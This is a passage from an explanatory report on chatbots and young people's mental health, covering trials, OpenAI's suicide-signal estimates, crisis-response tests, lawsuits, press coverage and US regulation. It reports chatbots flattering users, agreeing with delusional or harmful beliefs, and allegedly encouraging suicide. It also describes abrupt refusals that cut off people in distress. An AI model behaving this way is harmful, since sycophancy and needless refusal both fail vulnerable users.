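| ChatMind | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | No chatbot | 3 weeks | 2.67 (0.60 to 4.74) |
| ChatGPT | Same trial as ChatMind | No chatbot | 3 weeks | 2.47 (0.34 to 4.61) |
| Rosie | 400 pregnant people and new parents | Book club | 12 months | 0.23 (−0.59 to 1.05) |

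The ChatGPT result is the most direct evidence that an ordinary chatbot can relieve low mood, but dropout makes it less reliable. Only 36 of the 60 people in that group completed the final questionnaire, and people with a more positive attitude to AI were more likely to stay in the trial. If the 24 who left did no better than people without a chatbot, a 2.47-point benefit among those who stayed would average about 1.5 points across the whole group.

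ChatGPT also had no significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale. Kuta and colleagues treated these three comparisons and the PHQ-9 comparison as exploratory, so they didn't correct for the chance that one of the four would look significant by luck. A standard correction would raise the p-value for the PHQ-9 result from 0.02 to 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

Kuta and colleagues estimate that the smallest change that matters to patients is about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9, which is more than the average benefit of ChatGPT, ChatMind or Kai. But some people may still improve a lot when the average benefit is small. If a quarter of users improved by 10 points and the rest didn't improve, the average improvement would be 2.5 points.

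A much larger British trial found no benefit. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) asked 2,028 adults to talk to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study. The chatbot ran on Llama, a general-purpose model from Meta, which the researchers adjusted to range from cold and formal to very friendly. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either emotional, personal topics or British politics.

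The people who discussed their feelings ended the month with slightly worse emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations (0.01 to 0.11), equivalent to about a third of a point on the PHQ-9.

The emotional conversations probably didn't do direct harm. Kirk and colleagues also followed 1,506 people who had only one conversation. Compared with them, people who discussed their feelings for a month were no better or worse off, while people who discussed politics were slightly better off. This comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to a month of conversations or a single one.

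If the emotional conversations helped at all, the benefit was probably no more than 0.07 standard deviations, far below the 0.44 in the ChatGPT trial. This may be because Kuta and colleagues recruited partly through a mental wellbeing app and asked people to discuss their own problems, whereas the British participants were a cross-section of adults, many of whom presumably didn't have low mood to begin with. But the British trial deserves more weight, because it was about 14 times as large and had far fewer dropouts.

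Kirk and colleagues found a clearer reason for concern in participants who came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as an early sign of dependence. They estimate that one more person showed this pattern for every 11 who discussed emotional topics with a friendlier model instead of politics with a colder one. The researchers identified the pattern statistically from four weeks of ratings, and it is not a diagnosis of addiction.

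A 2025 trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is often cited as evidence that ChatGPT makes people lonely. The researchers asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. Participants who used it more ended up lonelier and socialised less, even after adjustment for how lonely and sociable they had been at the start.

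But the researchers randomised the topic and whether people typed or spoke, not the amount of use, so growing loneliness could have led to the heavier use. Personal topics led to slightly more loneliness than open-ended conversation (a coefficient of 0.03, on a scale from 1 to 4) but less emotional dependence on the chatbot.

Loneliness fell slightly overall, but that isn't evidence that chatbots helped either. Everyone in the trial had a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the fall could have come from something else, such as holidays or the season. The experiment in which people gave up ChatGPT is better evidence on loneliness because it changed whether people used the chatbot.

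A Canadian trial studied people of a similar age to those in the Rutgers-Harvard survey. Researchers at the University of British Columbia assigned first-semester students to text a supportive chatbot called Sam, text another first-year student they didn't know, or write one sentence a day in a journal. Over two weeks, loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a stranger, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Texting Sam had no such effect, although one researcher said in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* that they had designed it to be "the ideal supportive friend".

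The comparison was somewhat unfair to Sam because the paired students had met briefly in person before they started texting, as PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness* notes, and few participants were very lonely at the start.

Chatbots have generally done better in trials against a waiting list than against another activity, such as a book club or texting a stranger, so part of their apparent benefit probably comes from hope, attention or having something to do. But a waiting list is still a reasonable comparison. Ateev Mehrotra, who worked on RAND's first survey, argues in Brown University's *The AI therapist will see you now* (2025) that many people are choosing between a chatbot and nothing, because they can't get an appointment with a therapist.

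### Why Therabot's results don't carry over to ChatGPT

Therapy chatbots often have safeguards that ordinary ChatGPT lacks. Kai alerts a human support team, available at all hours, when it detects acute distress, according to Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips*. When Safespace detected thoughts of suicide or self-harm, it stopped generating replies and displayed an emergency message that university counsellors had helped to design, according to Pinna, Galletta and colleagues' *Supporting Student Mental Health With the Safespace Generative AI Chatbot* (2026). Safespace ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, so a product built on the same kind of model as ChatGPT can respond very differently in an emergency.

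Researchers also exclude many of the most vulnerable people from their studies, but nobody screens ChatGPT's users in this way. In the Safespace study, counsellors didn't offer the chatbot to students they considered high-risk, and the researchers excluded anyone who scored above 20 on the PHQ-9 or reported any thoughts of self-harm. Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment.

*I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) notes that people use self-guided mental health tools much less outside research than in trials. Even in the trial by Kuta and colleagues, who emailed participants twice a week to remind them about the study, only 62% of the ChatGPT group completed all nine conversations. People could also use ChatGPT too much. The heaviest user in the OpenAI and MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, and someone in a crisis could easily talk to a chatbot for hours.

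Therabot's developers, Heinz and colleagues, make a similar distinction, writing that companion chatbots are "not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (quoted in Psychiatric News, *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, 2025).

ChatGPT did about as well as ChatMind in the trial that compared them, but the interval for the difference ran from 2.59 PHQ-9 points in favour of ChatMind to 2.20 in favour of ChatGPT, so either could be clearly better. Safeguards are also meant for rare emergencies, which barely affect an average score.

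Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents, but a small trial can't rule out a fairly common harm. If something happens to none of n people, the highest rate reasonably consistent with the data is about 3/n, which is 5% for the 60 people in the ChatGPT group.

### Whether users can tell if a chatbot helped

In RAND's first survey, about 92% of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot found it helpful. That figure is based on 112 users, so its margin of error is about 5 points. In the English school survey, the figure was 55.9%.

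People can honestly report that a chatbot helped when it did nothing. The people on Therabot's waiting list improved by 2.63 points in four weeks. If they had confided in ChatGPT during those weeks, many would probably have credited it with the improvement.

The British trial shows that people can feel better after a conversation without being better a month later. Participants with the friendlier models liked them more and were in a slightly better mood after talking to them than participants with the colder models, but the groups' emotional health was no different by the end of the month. The ratings were still somewhat informative, since participants rated emotional conversations as less helpful than political ones, and the gap widened over the month.

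User ratings may even make chatbots worse at giving support. Companies train chatbots partly on which of two answers users prefer, and Mehrotra points out that people will probably choose the one that calls them brilliant. A therapist, though, sometimes has to tell a client that a thought is mistaken. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) argues that emotional support from a chatbot can carry subtle risks even when the exchange seems ordinary and helpful.

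Bad advice matters more if people act on it. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes research in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation. But in another experiment, people were less likely to adopt moral advice when the AI justified it badly.

### How many ChatGPT users show signs of suicidal planning

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, according to KTNV's *OpenAI says ChatGPT can now better respond to conversations about self-harm*. If ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, that would be 1.2 million people.

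Companies usually make estimates like this by running software over conversations to flag those that meet a definition. The software makes the same two kinds of error as a screening scale, but false alarms matter far more when the condition is this rare. Suppose it catches 80% of true cases and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. A true share of 0.06% would then show up as:

0.80 × 0.06% + 0.1% × 99.94% = about 0.15%

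If the software flagged no one wrongly but missed half of the true cases, the true share would be 0.3%, five times as high. OpenAI's figure is therefore a rough guide to the scale of the problem, and small changes in the method could alter it a lot.

Software may miss serious cases. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block content because a classifier underestimated its severity. The 0.15% figure also covers only explicit signs, so it might leave out someone who hints at suicide.

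The weekly figure doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. The yearly share must be between 0.15%, if the same people showed these signs every week, and 7.8% (52 × 0.15%), if different people did each week. The figure also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone more or less suicidal, because many of these users presumably had such thoughts before they opened it.

Researchers can study real conversations without relying on a company's analysis if users donate their chat histories. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) analysed 187,093 conversations from 766 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. A language model labelled 6,639 of them (3.5%) as being about mental health, an average of about nine per person. That share is close to the 2.9% that Anthropic classified as affective.

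The researchers treat these labels as exploratory, and people willing to share their chats may have less sensitive ones. But the participants also filled in a depression questionnaire, so the researchers can link what people discuss with ChatGPT to their symptoms, which isn't possible with OpenAI's estimate.

### How chatbots answer people in crisis

In 2025, Mehrotra and colleagues asked several general-purpose chatbots questions about suicide hundreds of times. They sorted the questions into three levels of risk and rated the answers. The chatbots almost always responded to the most dangerous questions by refusing to answer or recommending a suicide hotline. Their answers to less dangerous questions, such as what to say to a suicidal friend, varied a lot between chatbots.

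Refusing to answer keeps a chatbot from giving dangerous information, but it can still be a bad way to treat someone in distress. In interviews with Mehrotra's team, people with alcohol and drug problems said they were angry when a chatbot cut off the conversation. They compared it to a best friend walking out while you pour your heart out. Brown University quotes Mehrotra as saying that an abrupt referral to a hotline could be worse than offering some input.

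OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts for a ChatGPT update that it announced in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). In the company's own tests, the share of answers that followed its rules for sensitive conversations rose from 77% to 91% for prompts about suicide and from 27% to 92% for prompts about psychosis, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

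ChatGPT's failure rate on suicide prompts fell from 23% to 9%. A test can include a much higher share of difficult cases than ordinary use does, so the 9% can't be read as the failure rate in real conversations about suicide. OpenAI also wrote the rules behind that figure. Independent clinicians who reviewed difficult cases found 52% fewer problematic answers than with the older GPT-4o, KTNV reported. These results are over a year old, and newer models may do better or worse.

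Tests like these often rely on invented conversations or a single message, which may explain a puzzle described in *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026). Language models can respond appropriately to explicit crises, but they often give formulaic replies and agree with delusional or harmful beliefs. It isn't known why they perform differently in the laboratory than with real users.

The length of real conversations may be part of the answer. Suppose a chatbot gives an unsafe reply 1% of the time. If each reply were independent, the chance of at least one unsafe reply in a conversation with 100 replies would be:

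1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%

Real failures are probably not independent. A chatbot that has just agreed with a delusion is more likely to agree with the next one, so unsafe replies would cluster in fewer conversations but do more damage there. Mehrotra's team didn't test conversations hundreds of messages long.

OpenAI has said it is working to keep its safeguards reliable in long conversations and to make them work across separate chats. A later OpenAI post describes "safety summaries", which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise risk that becomes clear only over time. The company still calls this a difficult, long-term challenge.

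### Deaths, delusions and lawsuits

By late 2025, several families had sued AI companies over suicides. People have also reportedly developed delusions during long exchanges with chatbots that agreed with them. Mehrotra describes users, some of them previously stable, who became convinced that the FBI was watching them or that their ideas would change the world.

*The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing to Billions* (Dupré, 2026) reports on a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The paper draws on existing research to link emotional relationships with chatbots to addiction-like attachment, worsening symptoms, harmful advice and suicidal acts. It also lists possible benefits, including short-term reductions in loneliness. In the article's headline, chatbots "appear to be causing" serious harm, which is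 a stronger claim than the link described in the paper.

Such cases can show that a particular kind of harm is possible. If a complete chat log shows a chatbot encouraging someone to end their life, that remains true even if trials find that chatbots help people on average. A lawsuit begins as one side's allegations, but it can uncover logs and company documents that researchers rarely see. The accounts of delusions are also consistent with OpenAI's tests, in which fewer than a third of ChatGPT's answers to prompts about psychosis met the company's own standard before the October 2025 update.

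It's much harder to establish that someone would have lived, or stayed well, without the chatbot. A person who was already suicidal might have found the same information or encouragement elsewhere. A chatbot can still have contributed to a death that had several causes, and a court may treat that contribution differently than a researcher estimating an average effect would.

Case reports can't show how often chatbots harm people because nobody knows how many similar cases went unreported or how many people had similar conversations without coming to harm. The survey's past-month figure implies that roughly 8 million young Americans confide in chatbots. At a suicide rate of 15 per 100,000 people their age each year, about 1,200 of these users would die by suicide in a year even if chatbots had no effect.

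If chatbots raised or lowered the risk by 10%, there would be 120 more or 120 fewer deaths. A collection of tragic cases could look much the same either way, since no newspaper could identify the people who had survived because of a chatbot.

A randomised trial couldn't settle this either, because it would need about 11 million people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase from that starting rate. Studies that link chat histories to medical and death records, with users' consent, would be more realistic, but they would again have to account for people in distress being more likely to seek out a chatbot.

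## How the findings were received and what was proposed

### The first week of coverage

Rutgers issued a press release about the survey on 30 November 2026, and most of the early coverage closely followed it. Neuroscience News published a version that day, naming Rutgers as its source, and the health site News-Medical also ran a report. On 1 December, the Spanish news agency Europa Press published *Los chatbots de IA podrían cambiar la forma en que los adultos* (2026), which mostly translates the release's findings and quotations. The Russian doctor Хусаинов, writing for Medical Insider, and the Ukrainian outlet 24 Канал covered the survey the same day. Wong summarised it on 3 December for 2 Minute Medicine, a site aimed at clinicians.

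The text of the Neuroscience News article distinguished lifetime use from past-month use, but the caption of its top picture, "1 in 3 Young Adults Use AI Chatbots for Mental Health", and its web description both presented lifetime use as current use. Khusainov avoided this problem by writing that a third had used chatbots this way "at least once".

Some of the coverage also described a trend. Neuroscience News wrote that young adults "increasingly rely" on AI tools, although a one-time survey can't show an increase. 24 Канал went further, writing in its headline that young people were turning to AI more and more often "instead of psychologists". Its story reported no statistically significant link between chatbot use and professional help, which gives little support to the claim that AI is replacing psychologists.

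Хусаинов and 24 Канал both warned readers that the survey can't show what caused what. According to 24 Канал, the researchers allowed for an effect in either direction. Europa Press gave no such warning, and neither did the summary and list of key facts at the top of the Neuroscience News article, which are probably the only parts many people read. Neither outlet claimed that chatbots cause depression, but a reader who sees "higher symptoms" next to "risks of unregulated advice" could easily assume that they do.

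24 Канал cited a second study as evidence that the risks are real. Researchers at India's National Institute of Mental Health and Neurosciences had found safety problems in almost two thirds of the mental health chatbot apps they tested. But most of the young adults in the American survey may never have used an app built for mental health.

The survey drew little independent comment in the first week. Europa Press, Хусаинов and 24 Канал quoted no outside researchers or AI companies and mentioned no commentary in the journal. The closest thing to an independent expert reaction was the view of Хусаинов, a practising doctor, that distress probably comes before chatbot use. Critical letters to medical journals often take weeks or months to appear, so the lack of early criticism doesn't mean that other researchers accept the findings.

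### Advice to clinicians

Russell wants clinicians to ask young patients about chatbots the way they ask about other sources of health information. In the Europa Press story, Russell says that asking could reveal misleading or harmful advice and help patients work out when a chatbot is useful and when they need more support. Russell points out that young adults may already be discussing their mental health with a chatbot, whether or not they mention it at an appointment.

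RAND's follow-up survey supports that last point, since many of the chatbot users in it hadn't told their physicians. McBain and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from it and urged parents as well as clinicians to ask about chatbot use. Хусаинов suggests that parents ask their adult children calmly and without judgement. Tone probably matters, because about half of the chatbot users in the Rutgers-Harvard survey said they felt less judged by a chatbot than by people.

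This advice reaches only people who see a clinician, and in RAND's follow-up, about 70% of chatbot users hadn't recently talked to a physician about their mental health.

Asking at ordinary appointments, such as a visit for a sore throat or a contraceptive prescription, would reach more of them. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health*, Nadkarni, Faust and colleagues (2026) wrote a guide for the primary care providers who would have to ask, and warned that patients may mistake a chatbot's output for professional advice and may be unable to judge its accuracy, quality or biases.

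It's also unclear what happens after a clinician asks about chatbot use. A patient might drop a harmful habit or just learn not to mention it again. A fairly cheap trial could settle this. A random half of a group of clinics would add one question about chatbots to their intake forms, and researchers would then compare how patients fared in the two halves.

The researchers also called for more studies of how safe AI-generated mental health guidance is and how it affects social development and wellbeing over the long term. They want the results to inform safeguards and evidence-based guidelines.

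### Where the professional bodies stand

A year earlier, the American Psychological Association had advised people, in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), not to rely on chatbots for psychotherapy. It said so many people do because of growing loneliness, too few providers, and a health care system that discourages providers from accepting insurance. Allem gives much the same reasons for chatbot use among young adults, and adds stigma.

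By mid-2026 the association had begun advising people who were going to use chatbots anyway. Its guide for patients, summarised in eMHIC's *APA Releases Practical Guide for Using AI Safely in Mental Health*, accepts that a chatbot can help someone organise their thoughts, explore evidence-based coping strategies or prepare for an appointment, but says it shouldn't replace care from a licensed professional. epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), a synopsis for clinicians, recommends asking patients about chatbot use, as the Rutgers-Harvard researchers do. It adds that clinicians should look for signs of dependency and for distorted thinking that the chatbot has reinforced.

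The guide's rules for patients include verifying what a chatbot tells them and capping their use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or time with other people. A cap is easy to understand and check. Verification is harder, because the people who most need it may be the least able to do it. If Nadkarni and colleagues are right that patients often can't judge the quality of a chatbot's answer, telling them to verify it won't be enough. Someone whose panic attacks feel like heart attacks can look up whether a breathing exercise is a recognised technique. If a chatbot heard their side of an argument and agreed that their partner was manipulating them, they would find that much harder to check.

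The association also surveyed psychologists in April 2026. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports that 77% of the more than 1,200 respondents had patients who used AI. This can sound as if most patients do. But a psychologist needs only one such patient to count. If every psychologist saw 30 patients and each patient had a 5% chance of mentioning AI, the share of psychologists with at least one would be:

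1 − 0.95³⁰ = 79%

The 77% is therefore compatible with quite a small share of patients, or with a much larger share who mostly say nothing about it.

The American Psychological Association was more hopeful in a news release about the same survey than in its advisory. The release quoted an official named Evans as saying that AI tools could help meet the demand for care if they were based on psychological science and mental health scientists helped develop them. Evans thought they would work best alongside a relationship with a human professional. Only 24% of the psychologists expected patients ever to prefer therapy chatbots to people. That figure reflects predictions about patients' preferences from a profession with a stake in the answer, and doesn't measure whether chatbots or people work better.

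The American Psychiatric Association, a different organisation with the same initials, represents psychiatrists, who are medical doctors. In January, the American Psychiatric Association (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 of its members in the United States and Canada. Of these, 86% supported evidence-based standards for AI mental health apps, 83% supported stronger data privacy protections and 78% supported age restrictions for chatbots. These are the members' opinions, not the association's policy. Age restrictions would do little for the people in the Rutgers-Harvard survey because they were all adults.

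The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, has asked Congress for safeguards on AI mental health chatbots. It wrote to the leaders of three congressional groups concerned with AI and digital health, according to OPEN MINDS's *The AMA Urges Congress To Establish Safeguards For AI Mental Health Chatbots*. The AMA cited privacy breaches and responses that encourage self-harm, but accepted that the technology could widen access to mental health resources.

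### The hope that chatbots could ease the shortage

Hao Yu, a Harvard researcher who worked on RAND's surveys of young people, was more optimistic in an August 2026 interview with Powell for the Harvard Gazette, the university's news site. Yu said that only half of people with mental health needs get treatment and that the country is acutely short of psychiatrists, particularly child psychiatrists. A chatbot is patient, available at any hour and needs no appointment, which Yu thinks could be especially valuable in rural areas with few clinicians.

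Yu's condition is that the advice must be sound. AI companies have promised guardrails, but Yu said there is little evidence about how well they are keeping those promises. Yu also wants parents and physicians to talk with young people about their chatbot use. In practice, Yu and the Rutgers-Harvard researchers recommend much the same thing.

They assume different things about what a young person would do without a chatbot. Yu has in mind someone who can't get an appointment, for whom even mediocre advice might be better than none. Allem worries about someone who could have talked to a friend or a therapist and didn't. The surveys can't show which is more common. RAND's follow-up found no significant difference in use between metropolitan and other areas, which is some evidence against the rural part of Yu's argument.

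Yu also sees an advantage in AI being "nice" and rarely harsh, while Mehrotra worries about chatbots that flatter their users.

The unrounded figures show that use rose by 47% in a year, not by 60% as the Gazette reported. Yu described the change as going from one in eight young people to almost one in five, and those rounded fractions give 60% (20 / 12.5 = 1.6).

### Public opinion

Americans are more pessimistic than Yu. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults whether chatbots do more to help or to hurt people who use them for support. For loneliness, 39% thought they did more to hurt and 19% thought they did more to help (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*). For depression the split was 36% to 17%. Opinion was closer on stress, at 29% to 22%.

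About three in ten people weren't sure, and that share rises steeply with age. The answers on depression show how much this affects the comparison between age groups:

| Age | More hurt | More help | Not sure | "Hurt" as a share of those who chose hurt or help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 41% | 23% | 20% | 64% |
| 30–49 | 36% | 20% | 30% | 64% |
| 50–64 | 34% | 15% | 35% | 69% |
| 65 and over | 32% | 8% | 46% | 80% |

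Adults under 30 were the most likely to say that chatbots help people with depression and also the most likely to say that chatbots hurt them, because fewer adults in this age group were unsure. Among people who chose one of those answers, the oldest group was the most negative.

The age group that uses chatbots most for emotional support is also doubtful about them, and some of the doubters must be users. In the Rutgers-Harvard survey, 34% of young adults had tried a chatbot for support, but only 23% of adults under 30 told Pew that chatbots do more to help people with depression. Even if everyone in that 23% had used a chatbot this way, about a third of users would not share their view. This fraction is rough because the two surveys cover slightly different ages.

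In RAND's first survey, by contrast, about 92% of users found the advice helpful. The difference may arise because RAND asked young people about their own experience, whereas Pew asked about people in general. People often think a technology is fine for themselves but bad for others. A student might be glad of the help ChatGPT gave her before an exam and still worry about other users because she has read about the lawsuits over suicides. Pew's figures measure what people believe about chatbots, so they are weak evidence about whether chatbots hurt anyone.

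Asian adults were more positive than other groups. On loneliness, 37% of them said chatbots do more to help and 25% said they do more to hurt, although Pew's sample of Asian adults included only English speakers.

Rutgers Health's *Researchers Find New Jerseyans Want Regulations Around AI and Mental Health* describes a survey of 1,568 New Jersey adults. Nearly six in ten supported regulating how chatbots interact with people seeking mental health advice. Elizabeth Stone led the study, which is separate from Allem's, though both come from Rutgers. The sample came from a probability panel, and the margin of error was 3.2 points.

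Support was higher, at nearly three-fourths, among people who had used AI for mental health topics. If one in six respondents had done so, as KFF found nationally, that group would number about 260, and support among everyone else would be roughly 56%. A gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

Ashley Koning, who directs the polling centre, described this as "firsthand experience making people more supportive of oversight, not less". Experience could have that effect if people had received bad advice. But the poll, like the Rutgers-Harvard survey, questioned people only once, so it can't show whether using chatbots changed their views. Users may be younger than non-users, or more worried about mental health in general, and may have favoured regulation before they first used ChatGPT. Koning also called the state's view "remarkably clear and unified", which overstates the agreement,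 since about four in ten people didn't support regulation.

"Regulation" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban, so people who support it may want different rules. Stone's team acknowledges that researchers still need to find out which kinds of regulation people support.

### Whether chatbots are unregulated

Europa Press quotes Allem as saying that chatbots remain largely unregulated as medical devices and could therefore mislead people or fail to respond safely in a crisis. Neuroscience News uses similar wording without quotation marks, so it may have come from the press office. Хусаинов went further, writing that nobody checks what chatbots say about mental health, but companies and independent researchers do test their answers. Most general-purpose chatbots don't need a regulator's approval before the public can use them.

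Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat, cure, mitigate or prevent a disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges this largely from what the company claims. A company needs the agency's authorisation to sell a chatbot as a treatment for depression, but usually not to sell a general assistant, even if millions of people use it to talk about their depression. The FDA also leaves low-risk "general wellness" products alone, such as an app that promises to help people relax.

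When an FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI, the agency hadn't authorised any. Allem's remark is therefore a fair description of how device law treats ChatGPT and similar products.

This arrangement perversely puts the most scrutiny on companies that make medical claims, which are the ones most likely to have run trials. Woebot's makers closed the app in 2025, and its founder partly blamed the cost and difficulty of getting FDA authorisation. In the American Psychiatric Association's survey, 77% of psychiatrists supported FDA clearance for mental health AI. But if clearance applied only to products sold for mental health, it would miss the chatbots that most people use.

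"Unregulated as medical devices" also doesn't mean unregulated. Several states passed laws in 2025 that deal with AI therapy or companion chatbots:

| State | Who must comply | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Anyone offering therapy to the public | Only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for support tasks, but not to hold therapeutic conversations with clients. |
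| Nevada | Providers of AI systems | They may not claim that a system can provide professional mental health care. |
| Utah | Suppliers of mental health chatbots | They must tell users that the chatbot is an AI, and may not sell users' identifiable health information. |
| New York | Operators of AI companions | They must have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and must regularly remind users that they aren't talking to a person. |
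| California | Operators of companion chatbots | They must maintain and publish a procedure for handling suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Extra rules protect minors. |

The laws in Illinois and Nevada mainly restrict what companies may offer or advertise as therapy. Illinois can impose a fine of up to $10,000 for each violation. Neither law stops a 20-year-old in Chicago from asking ChatGPT how to cope with a breakup, because no company has offered it to her as therapy. The two laws therefore don't cover most of the behaviour that the Rutgers-Harvard survey measured.

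New York's and California's rules come closer to addressing Allem's concern about crises, because they cover how a chatbot must respond to someone who is suicidal, whatever the company calls the product. They clearly apply to chatbots designed to act as a friend or partner. Whether they also apply to general-purpose chatbots depends on how courts and regulators read the definitions, which are based on features such as sustaining a relationship over many conversations. A chatbot that remembers what a user said last week and follows up on it looks much more like a companion than one that starts afresh each time.

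These laws also barely regulate the quality of everyday advice. A company could comply with all five while its chatbot reassured an anxious student 30 times a night, because reassuring someone doesn't count as claiming to provide therapy or failing to refer someone in crisis.

The list is growing so quickly that the 2025 laws are only a partial guide to the rules by the end of 2026. Legislators across the country have introduced more than 400 bills on health-related uses of AI since 2025, according to Rutgers Health. New Jersey, where Allem works and where Stone's team ran its poll, had no rules on the subject when the results came out.
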